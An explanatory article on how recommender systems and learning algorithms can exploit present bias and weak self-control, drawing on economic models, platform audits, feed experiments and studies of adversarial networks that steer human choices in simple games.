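# How algorithmic systems use behavioural data to exploit human weaknesses in choice

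## What does it mean to steer people with their own behavioural data?

Steering people with their own behavioural data means using what they did before to choose what they see next, in order to change what they do. Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases, pauses and messages. Recommender systems learn from these records to predict how a person will respond, then use the predictions to choose and order what that person sees. Video apps, social networks, online shops and news sites all run them. A company can use behavioural data to find what a customer wants, but also to find the offer, or the hour of the night, at which a customer will do something they had decided against. Lawyers, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all studied that second use, and regulators have since turned their attention to it.

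### One evening on a video app

Suppose a nurse with an early shift opens TikTok at half past ten, meaning to watch for ten minutes. Without searching for anything, she skips the first clip after a second and watches the next, of a man folding dumplings, to the end. In a published outline of its recommender system, TikTok says the signals it uses include which videos a person watched, finished, liked or skipped, along with region, language setting and the phone's operating system.

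The system uses these records to estimate how likely the nurse is to finish each video in a large pool, skip it, like it, share it or watch it for a certain time. It combines the estimates into one score per video, ranks the videos, replaces any that are too alike and shows her the top of the list. The estimates also draw on other people's records. If a stranger watched the same two videos as she did and then a third, the system becomes more likely to show her the third. She gets more dumpling videos and finishes some of those too, which adds to the records used to choose the next batch.

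Personalisation means fitting content, offers or arguments to what a company knows about an individual. Engagement is the measured use that results (session length, clicks, likes, return visits). On short-video platforms the main measure of engagement is watch time, according to *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), but much finer records are also useful, such as when in a video a viewer clicks "like". *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that gives extra ranking weight to likes that come late in a video, on the theory that a late like reflects deeper appreciation. Watch time rose by 0.13 per cent and the rate of interactions by 3.5 per cent.

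At twenty past twelve the nurse is still watching, and the page keeps loading new clips. *The behavioural science of online harm and manipulation*, a paper by Costa and Halpern from the British policy group the Behavioural Insights Team, points out that bottomless pages remove the breaks at which people would otherwise stop and turn to something else. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll among the app's addictive features, along with autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender.

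Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts on TikTok's phone app to test whether users can get it to stop showing them a topic. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The researchers copied each account's feed history onto new accounts, so that several accounts with the same past could behave differently from there on. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others marked videos on the topic "Not Interested". Both signals reduced the amount of material on the topic. The button usually reduced it more, though users can reach it only through the share menu or by pressing and holding on a video. In a last round of 200 videos, half of the copies went back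 to watching the topic, and many of their feeds filled up with it again. This happened more with cooking and fitness than with betting.

Scripts ran these accounts, so the audit measures how the feed responds but doesn't show what a tired person would do with it. Findings from such audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran several audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce. For instance, earlier studies had concluded that watching beyond three quarters of a video added little to personalisation, but the rerun found otherwise. It did confirm that watching is enough to personalise a feed, even without likes or follows.

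### Reading a choice as a wish

The log records that the nurse watched for an hour and fifty minutes, but not that she meant to stop at twenty to eleven. To conclude that she wanted to watch for that long, we have to assume that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. There are good reasons to make this assumption. Hardly anyone wants to fill in a questionnaire after every clip, and a person who watches a cooking video to the end usually did like it.

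Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, rely on it in their daily work. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Adding one such reward raised time in the app by 0.26 per cent and watch time by 0.21 per cent, which the engineers took as a sign of a better user experience. Its successor, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), treats time in the app as the most important metric. In one version of the training, the reward came mainly from how long videos played. The engineers noticed that this version favoured time in the app over likes and other interactions, and concluded that a mix of reward signals matters. Time spent may be a fair measure of satisfaction for someone with a free evening, but by the same measure the collapse of the nurse's plan is a success.

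### Three weaknesses

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which can lead people to depart from their own earlier plans. *Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 article by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, gives an everyday example, though they did not test it experimentally. If people were asked in February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, almost all would choose the seven. If they were asked again on the morning of 1 April, most would put the work off.

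Self-undermining reasoning is a chain of steps that each seem sound to the person but lead to a result they would reject by their own standards. For example, a man spends £900 on repairs to an old car, and then the gearbox fails. He reasons that selling the car now would waste the £900, that a car with so many new parts is nearly a sound car, and that one more repair is therefore the thrifty choice. He would have refused to spend the total if a friend had proposed it at the start.

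Then there is weak control over desire. Someone has decided that another handful of crisps isn't worth it, still thinks so, and eats them.

Eating the crisps looks much like postponing the work from the outside, but the two people think differently while doing it. Someone with present bias misjudges a trade-off over time, so on 1 April postponing looks like the better option to them. The crisp-eater judges the trade-off correctly but fails to act on that judgement. This difference probably matters for remedies. A vivid reminder of tomorrow's consequences might change the mind of the person postponing work, but moving the bowl would do more good for the crisp-eater, who already knows it would be better to stop.

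Costa and Halpern distinguish between first-order and second-order preferences. People express first-order preferences through what they do when temptation is in front of them, and these are the preferences a viewing log records. Second-order preferences are the choices people make for themselves on reflection, away from the temptation.

### Present bias in numbers

Some models of self-control divide a person into two selves, one impulsive and one patient. The standard model of present bias gets by with a single formula. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968, and the economist David Laibson took it up in the 1990s, as did O'Donoghue and Rabin. The person adds up costs and benefits period by period, but multiplies everything later than the present by a factor β (beta) below 1:

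value = u₀ + β × (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gets right now, u₁ is what they get in the next period, and so on, with costs as negative numbers. A β of 1 means no present bias. The full model also has a factor for ordinary impatience, which shrinks the weight on each further period a little more. Leaving it out isolates the bias.

Now take a person with β = 0.5, for whom an evening of scrolling brings 5 now and costs 8 tomorrow, in tiredness and a bad shift. When they plan a day ahead, both numbers lie in the future, so the factor applies to both:

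0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5

Scrolling is worth less than nothing, and they decide against it. The next evening, with the phone in hand, the 5 is in the present and only the 8 shrinks:

5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1

So they scroll, and the log records a preference for scrolling, although they have learned nothing new since they made the plan and their tastes haven't changed. A day ahead, this person approves of scrolling only if the later harm is below 5. In the moment, they accept any harm up to 10, because a present-biased person will take an immediate reward even if the later harm is up to 1/β times as large. They therefore break their plan every evening that the harm falls between 5 and 10.

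A person with ordinary impatience keeps to their plan. Suppose someone else values everything half as much for each day of delay. Scrolling is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.25 × 8 = 0.5 to them a day ahead, and 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 in the moment. Both figures are positive, so this person plans to scroll and then does. The two people leave the same entry in the log, although one carried out a plan and the other abandoned one.

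### Knowing about one's own bias

A sophisticated person foresees their own present bias and can plan around it, while a naive person does not foresee it. Laibson (2018) illustrates the difference with two smokers. The sophisticated smoker says, "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would." The naive smoker is sure they will quit next week, despite many years of failing to quit.

Once the app is open, both types scroll, because foresight makes no difference to a single choice between now and later. The day before, however, the sophisticated person expects to scroll and so has a reason to want a commitment device, which is a restriction people place on their own later choices, such as a time limit on the app. The naive person expects to keep to the plan and sees no use for one. Some people fall in between, such as someone whose β is 0.5 but who believes it will be 0.8 tomorrow.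 They know they have a weakness, but they calculate that scrolling will be worth 5 − 0.8 × 8 = −1.4 and wrongly conclude that they do not need a limit.

Self-knowledge can hurt people with present bias, as O'Donoghue and Rabin show. In their example, a person has a free ticket for one of four Saturdays, and the films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Someone without present bias waits for the 13. A naive person with β = 0.5, who counts later films at half their value, plans to wait too, but uses the ticket on the third Saturday because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated person has the same bias but knows it, so they foresee that they would use the ticket on the third Saturday. They also foresee that on the second Saturday they would take the 5, because it beats half of 8. On the first Saturday they therefore compare 3 now with half of 5, and go to the worst film of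 the four.

Foreseeing one's own lapses in self-control tends to help when the unpleasant part of a task comes first, as with writing a report, because it shows the consequences of delay. Scrolling, like going to the cinema, puts the pleasure first, and there the same foresight can lead people to give in sooner. Someone who expects to start scrolling at eleven anyway, and has no way to stop themselves, may as well start at ten. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, meaning that they only partly foresee their lapses.

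### Where the concern came from

People worried about sellers exploiting such weaknesses before recommender systems existed. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for this practice. They argued that if people depart from rational choice in predictable ways, some companies will profit from it, and competitors that don't may be forced out of the market. A common example is a price of $9.99, which shoppers perceive as closer to $9 than to $10.

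That trick works on shoppers in general, but Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that data would let companies find the weak points of individual shoppers. People now deal with sellers through devices and pages that someone else designed, so a company can record what a customer looked at and nearly bought, alter the page for each visitor, and choose when to get in touch. Calo suggested that a company might model how a customer normally behaves, look for profitable departures from that pattern, and note the circumstances: the time of day, the place, even the background colour of the page. It could then watch for those circumstances to recur, without needing to know why the customer had behaved differently. In one of his imagined cases, a dieter gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when he is least able to resist.

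Calo accepted that salespeople have always sized up their customers and that mass advertising has long been systematic. He thought the combination of the two was new, and called it the "systemization of the personal". He wanted courts and regulators to step in only where the company's interests clearly diverge from the customer's, since some personalisation helps the customer, as when a website adapts to a visitor's eyesight. He said himself that much of this was a forecast. His early signs included a patent application for advertising built on behavioural economics and a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people, neither of which shows that companies could find individual biases in their data.

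Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) considered any program that learns from experience and whose reward depends on what its user does, and they classified the ways it can influence that user. Coercion restricts the user's options, as when a viewer must sit through an advertisement to reach a video. Deception misrepresents the options, as clickbait does. They called everything else persuasion and divided it into trading and nudging. In trading, the program offers something that serves the user's goals as well as its own. In nudging, it works on the user's biases and mental shortcuts without changing what the options are worth. A nudge can be welcome, like a fitness tracker's prompt to get up and walk. They also warned that long exposure to recommendations can slowly change what a person believes or wants.

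Their sharpest objection is to treating clicks as revealed preferences. A click shows that an item was rewarding enough to click, but not why, so the program may be learning what people cannot resist instead of what they want. They cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers used readers' clicks to model which headlines appeal to the BBC's online audience. When applied to other outlets, the model rated three tabloids as more appealing to BBC readers than the BBC itself. People may choose a news site for its reliability and still click on its most lurid headline, in which case a feed built from clicks alone would give them tabloid news.

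A working definition of manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting a weakness in how they decide instead of giving them reasons, though the exact wording is disputed. By this definition, a system isn't manipulating the nurse if it shows her cooking videos because she enjoys cooking, but it is if it saves the best one for the moment she is about to put the phone down because its records show that this keeps her up.

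## How can a system that tries to please its users end up feeding their impatience?

A company that sincerely wants the nurse to be happy may still keep her up past midnight if it measures her happiness by how long she watches. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this mistake in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the host can't tell these cases apart by looking at the bowl.

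### Two selves and one session

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a foresighted self. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.
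- v is what the foresighted self gains from an item, on average, while it still wants more.
- W is what the user gives up per item by not doing something else, such as sleeping.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the foresighted self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items bring it nothing, but each one still costs W.

The platform sees only how long the session lasts.

A session has two parts. The first runs until the foresighted self has had enough. The chance of that is 1 − q after each item, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. Each of these items has a net value of v − W.

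In the second part, the user has had enough and will leave as soon as an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That may happen at once, in which case the second part has no items at all. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The average number is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Putting the two parts together gives:

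expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

A higher q or p makes the session longer. But as long as v is larger than W, a higher q adds items that benefit the user, while a higher p adds items that only take up time. If p is zero and v stays the same, longer sessions mean happier users, and the platform is right to treat behaviour as a sign of preference.

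The foresighted self also decides whether to open the app. It knows what the impulsive self will do, which makes it sophisticated in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense, and it stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues don't specify why the impulsive self overrides the foresighted one during the session. The formulas would be the same whether the cause was present bias, weak control over desire or inattention.

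### Every test succeeds until the user leaves

A user with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each, after subtracting the value of their time. Suppose the platform tries content that is increasingly moreish but otherwise the same.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
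| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29, if the user came | −9 |

Platforms usually decide on changes with A/B tests, which show a new version to randomly chosen users and compare the results with the old version's. If the tests compare session lengths, 0.5 beats 0, 0.9 beats 0.5, and 10/11 beats 0.9. The user's benefit falls each time, but the tests don't measure it.

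The ten wanted items are worth 20 in every row, and each item watched reduces the benefit by 1, so the benefit is 20 minus the length of the session. The longest session this user will accept is therefore 20 items, which leaves them no better off than if they had never opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, and the content is worth the user's time to begin with, the version that maximises engagement gives the user a benefit of exactly zero.

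At p = 0.95, a visit would leave the user 9 worse off, so the foresighted self stops opening the app and the session length drops from 20 to zero. The company sees engagement rise with every change until it suddenly loses the user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, and who are often among the heaviest users.

That sudden exit depends on users foreseeing that they will stay too long. A naive user, who expects to stop after the ten wanted items, would expect a benefit of 10 at p = 0.95 and keep coming back, despite losing 9 on each visit. Tests on naive users would always favour more moreish content. Real people presumably learn something from evenings they regret, so their visits seem more likely to decline slowly than to stop suddenly or continue unchanged.

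Users also differ in what else they could be doing. At p = 0.9, the user in the table still gains 1, but someone whose time is worth 1.2 per item would lose 2.8 and so stays away. A company that tracks its visitors' average session length will not notice that this person has gone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting visitors as well, because long sessions with falling visitor numbers are a sign of high moreishness.

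### Crisps, salad and the content manifold

A platform chooses things like topic, length and style, and each choice comes with some combination of p, q and v, which the platform can't set directly. Kleinberg and colleagues call the full range of available combinations the content manifold. It can be pictured as a curve or surface in a space whose axes are p, q and v. The platform moves along it in whatever direction makes sessions longer, but can't observe their values.

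On some manifolds, maximising engagement also makes users happier. This happens, for example, if the platform can lengthen sessions only by making better videos, so that v and q rise together while p stays at zero. The table above describes the opposite case, where only p can change.

Most content probably lies between the two, since things that are hard to put down are often also more enjoyable. If v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 towards 1, with q and W as before, the user's benefit climbs from 10 to a peak of 14.7 when p is about 0.68. It then falls, returning to 10 at p = 0.9 and reaching zero just above 0.95. The session keeps growing throughout, from 10 items at p = 0 to 12 at the peak, 19 at p = 0.9 and more than 29 when the benefit reaches zero. So engagement tests help the user at first, but session lengths don't show when the tests begin to do harm.

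Content can also be engaging because it takes longer to satisfy people, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. This can happen even when users have no impulsive self. With p at zero, if v falls from 2 to 1.4 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the session doubles from 10 items to 20, but the benefit drops from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or keep people wanting more for longer at a lower value per item. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what benefits users when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

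A platform could find out which kind of manifold it is on by asking people after a session how happy they were with the time they spent. In the model, if q is larger than p, the longest sessions belong mostly to people who still wanted more, so reported benefit should eventually rise with session length; if p is larger, it should eventually fall. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to check how far engagement can be trusted.

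The app's layout matters too. Autoplay raises p because it gives the foresighted self fewer chances to step in. A menu of videos makes the user choose, which interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is a new temptation. If each has a 20 per cent chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent with five thumbnails and 89 per cent with ten. A platform that sets the number of options by testing for engagement will tend to offer more than is best for the user, although the model also allows cases where it offers too few.

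### Learning habits as if they were wishes

The model concerns only session length, but most software that learns from people relies on the same assumption. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) that designers wrongly treat what users do as evidence of their normative preferences, meaning what they would prefer on rational consideration. An algorithm that learns from habits may pick up preferences that people no longer endorse, or never did. Most smokers want to quit, for example, but their purchases look like those of people who want cigarettes.

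Context can mislead an algorithm in the same way. Workers save more for retirement when the deductions come automatically out of future pay rises than when they come out of present income. An algorithm would infer from records of the first arrangement that people like to save, and from the second that they don't. Morewedge and colleagues also point to Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lighter ones. Their article is a short commentary, and it supports the Netflix example with a 2009 paper on online DVD rentals, which is weak evidence about streaming.

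Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, explain most fully why more data would not help. They imagine a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so has been keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces these with large bags, then orders more of them. With more data, it would predict the owner's eating even better and order still more Doritos. The maker has no reason to want this, since it earns money only if customers like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it. To learn what the owner wants, the designers would need a theory of how wishes turn into behaviour, so that they could infer the wishes from the behaviour.

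The article's main real-world example is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. It found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for white and Black users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. When asked which posts they wanted to see, people seemed to value friends inside and outside their own group equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same bias, perhaps because people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

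Asking people what they want can't fully replace observing their behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining the two, because people often can't explain their own preferences and behaviour can reveal tastes they didn't know they had.

### What profit adds

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-meaning platform to show that good intentions are not enough, but accept that profit may be a large part of the problem. Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more adverts.

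In the worked case, a well-meaning company and a profit-seeking one would both end up at p = 10/11, where sessions are longest. If a survey then revealed that users were getting nothing out of these sessions, the well-meaning company would go back to less moreish content, but the profit-seeking one would have no reason to as long as people kept coming.

Profit can also give companies a reason not to feed users' impatience, since users who leave bring in no money. *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (Morewedge et al., 2024) describes how Meta limited Facebook notifications to the most relevant ones. Visits fell at first, then recovered and grew over the long term. If Meta had judged the change by its early results, it would have dropped it, even though it was good for business. Morewedge and colleagues add that algorithms built by governments and non-profits also fail their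 users, which the profit motive can't explain.

### Users who push back, and systems that keep learning

The model defines benefit as benefit to the foresighted self, so it ignores any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the nineteenth video. If the model counted that pleasure, and each unwanted item gave enough of it to make up for the lost time, the user in the table would be as well off at p = 0.9 as at p = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the foresighted self's preferences as the person's real ones, and whether they should is an ethical question that can't be settled by mathematics.

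The model also assumes that users form no habits and that the platform does not adapt to them during a session. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines what a user would have to do to train an algorithm that does adapt. Here the foresighted self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. Suppose that tempting videos hold a user for 20 minutes on average and useful ones for 5. If she accepts both every time, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will show her the tempting ones. For the useful ones to yield more viewing time per recommendation, she has to turn down more than three in four of the tempting ones, because a quarter of 20 minutes is 5.

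A user who refuses a video gives up the enjoyment of watching it now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up serving the algorithm's goal. Present-biased people lack the foresight this requires. A mildly inconvenient way to signal disinterest, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead a user needs to look. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is roughly such a signal, and in the audit with automated accounts, it usually worked better than skipping. Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that offers constant affirmation may keep people talking for longer while delaying their progress.

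Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why real systems would drift towards moreish content. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. People's reactions to what it shows them then become its next training data. Lerman's is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives field evidence of such a loop. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good, its recommender learned from users' responses, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended.

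### Evidence from real feeds

Measuring p, q and v on a working platform would be hard. Experiments have mostly tested the looser claim that ranking by engagement gives people something other than what they say they want.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), but rated the engagement-ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranking made people spend more time on the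 site. In the model's terms, the feed as a whole was closer to salad than to crisps, but its political tweets were closer to crisps.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. In the Facebook audit, by contrast, the feed favoured people's own group and their stated preferences did not. People seem to keep some biases even after reflection, so a feed built on their stated wishes would reproduce those biases.

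A later study of X, formerly Twitter, compared people's feeds with their answers to a questionnaire about values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the 715 participants' values than posts that matched them. Replies were the likely reason. They made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm seemed to learn a great deal from replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that this was no longer true. He said the company had recently given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, which had cut such provocative material by an order of magnitude.

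The study was observational and used data from autumn 2024. It is good evidence that people don't always like what they engage with. It is weaker evidence about impulsiveness, because an angry reply takes more effort than a like, and some people may think the argument is worth having.

Randomised experiments allow firmer conclusions about cause. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. This fits the claim that people can use a service more without being better off. It does not show that they were worse off, and life satisfaction is a blunt measure of a feed's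 effects.

Another experiment placed 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky on one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. After the election, people on the engagement-based feed enjoyed Bluesky less than those on a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, although the model would suggest an increase.

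The model predicts that engagement drops when content becomes too moreish, but this drop is harder to find. One possible sign comes from a 2024 experiment that altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of nearly ten thousand volunteers to make them less divisive. Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, and the researchers say they don't know why. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had made its feed so provocative that people found the altered feeds a relief and used the site more. If so, X had passed the point where the model predicts users begin to stay away, and less moreish content brought some of them back. A comparison of three platforms can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between their users.

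## Can a machine learn people's weak points from records of their choices?

In 2014 Calo predicted that companies would find people's weak points in behavioural data without having to understand them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that this can work, at least in simple computer games. Using only records of other people playing, they trained software to steer players towards outcomes they had picked in advance. Because they gave the software this goal, their experiments don't show whether a system would start steering people without being told to.

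### An imitation to practise on

Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of attempts, far more than anyone could run on live volunteers. Dezfouli and colleagues got round this by first training a neural network to imitate people. The network reads the record of a game round by round (what the person saw, what they chose, whether it paid) and keeps a short numerical summary of the game so far, from which it predicts the next choice. Training reduces its total error:

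error = −Σ log(probability the network gave to the choice the person made)

When a person makes a choice, it adds 0.22 to the error if the network had given that choice an 80 per cent chance, and 1.61 if the network had given it only 20 per cent. The networks that imitated people were tiny, ranging from three to ten units according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*.

The researchers then froze the imitation and trained a second network to steer it. The second network plays against the imitation repeatedly and earns a reward when the imitation does what the researchers want. Because an early move can affect choices much later, the second network learns to plan over the whole game, and may give something away at the start to gain more at the end.

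In the final stage, new people play the games. In two of the three, the imitation tracks each person's choices instead of making its own, and updates its summary after each one. The steering system uses this summary to select what the person faces next. Neither network is given a list of human biases.

### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first game, a person chooses 100 times between a left and a right square. A smiley face means they have earned a cent, and a sad face means they haven't. Before each choice, the steering system decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. It tries to make the person prefer one square, say the left. But it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply reward the left one more often.

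The imitation learned from the records of 484 people. Another 157, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then played against the steering system. They chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from equal rewards.

The method works because people see only the rewards they collect. Suppose the system must place ten rewards on the right. If it places them in rounds when the person is equally likely to choose either side, the person will find about five. If it waits for rounds when the person is 90 per cent likely to choose left, they will find about one.

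Simulated games show how the system creates such rounds. In one, it steadily rewarded choices of the left square until the imitation had settled there, then began placing rewards on the right when the imitation would not see them. From then on it rewarded left choices only now and then, which was enough to maintain the preference and saved rewards for later. When the imitation strayed to the right, the system rewarded left choices more often for a while to draw it back. In another game, the imitation tended to try the right square once, get nothing and return to the left. The system responded by placing a reward on the right in the next round, just after the imitation had gone back.

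### Errors and investments

The second game tests response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. A person sees 350 symbols and has to press the space bar for all but 35 rare ones. The steering system controls only the order in which they appear. The 139 people who got the system's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw the rare symbols at random points. The records of those 770 people were used to train the imitation.

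People make more errors late in the game, so the system put more of the rare symbols there. It still spread them out, probably because clustering them would have kept people alert. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, and the two groups played at different times, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap.

In this game, unlike the others, the system received no information about the person playing. It exploited a weakness that most people share, which requires behavioural data but not personalisation. This game comes closest to exploiting weak self-control, since people know they shouldn't press and do it anyway, though more from habit than desire.

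The third game has ten rounds. In each, a person receives 20 units, each worth one cent, and may invest some of them with a trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled sum as they like. If the person invests 10 and the trustee returns a third of the resulting 30, both finish the round with 20. If the trustee returns nothing, the person has 10 and the trustee 30.

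Dezfouli and colleagues trained a model to imitate investors, using the choices of 232 people whose trustee had repaid them at random. They then used the model to train two systems to play the trustee and steer investors' choices. One was trained to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random, but a random trustee is easy to beat, and many people would think of the same strategy.

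The other system tried to equalise the two sides' total earnings, and with 155 people it left a smaller gap than the random trustee or the greedy system. It also had to build trust early, because no repayment can equalise a round in which the investment is too small. For example, someone who invests 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee gets 12 at most.

### When the imitation is wrong

In the two-square game, the steering system got the imitation to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people. Measured from an even split, about three quarters of the effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because the people who supplied the training data differed from those who took the test. More generally, they point out that a steering system can push a game into situations that rarely arise in ordinary play, where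 the imitation has little data to draw on.

A strategy designed for the wrong kind of chooser does much worse. The researchers trained another steering system against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and, after each choice, corrects the estimate for the option it chose:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

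The number α sets the speed of learning. With an estimate of 0.4 and an α of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.7, while no reward lowers it to 0.2. The estimate for the option not chosen stays the same, so rewards can be hidden from a Q-learner too. The system trained for Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but it got the imitation of people to do so only 58.1 per cent of the time. The system trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2 per cent of the time.

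The researchers ran these cross-tests only in simulation, not on people, but the results suggest that control over the rewards achieves little without a good model of the person. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found something similar when they simulated the game with reward schedules fixed in advance, of which there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶. A schedule optimised for a Q-learner made it choose the target 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a schedule based on intuition and 53 per cent for one optimised for a different model of choice.

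An imitation can also predict people well without behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates this with a game in which the better of two options changes partway through. People often repeat their last choice, so a model that always predicts a repeat is fairly accurate. But when the model makes the choices itself, it settles on one option and stays with it after the change. In the same paper, some runs of Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) and meant to predict human behaviour across many tasks, also failed to adapt to the change. A steering system practises on an imitation that makes its own choices, so it could learn to exploit quirks that people don't have.

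Better training data can narrow the gap. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) describes a method that picks the tasks on which existing models predict people worst and collects human choices on them. On two new sequences, a network trained this way followed people's choices more closely than one trained on a third more data from randomly picked tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues proposed a related remedy: retrain the imitation on the people it failed to steer and try again. An app company could do this routinely, because its logs already record how users responded to whatever it tried.

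### A regular pattern works as well

The two-square game later became a contest in which researchers submitted methods for placing the rewards and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describes the winning entry. It relies on the idea that people like regularity, rather than on a trained model of people. The target square first gives a reward on every second click, then on every third, fourth and fifth, so there is always a new pattern to discover. If the person tries the other square, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The other square's rewards mostly come either at the same moments as the target's, when the person is likely to stay with the target, or in the last few rounds.

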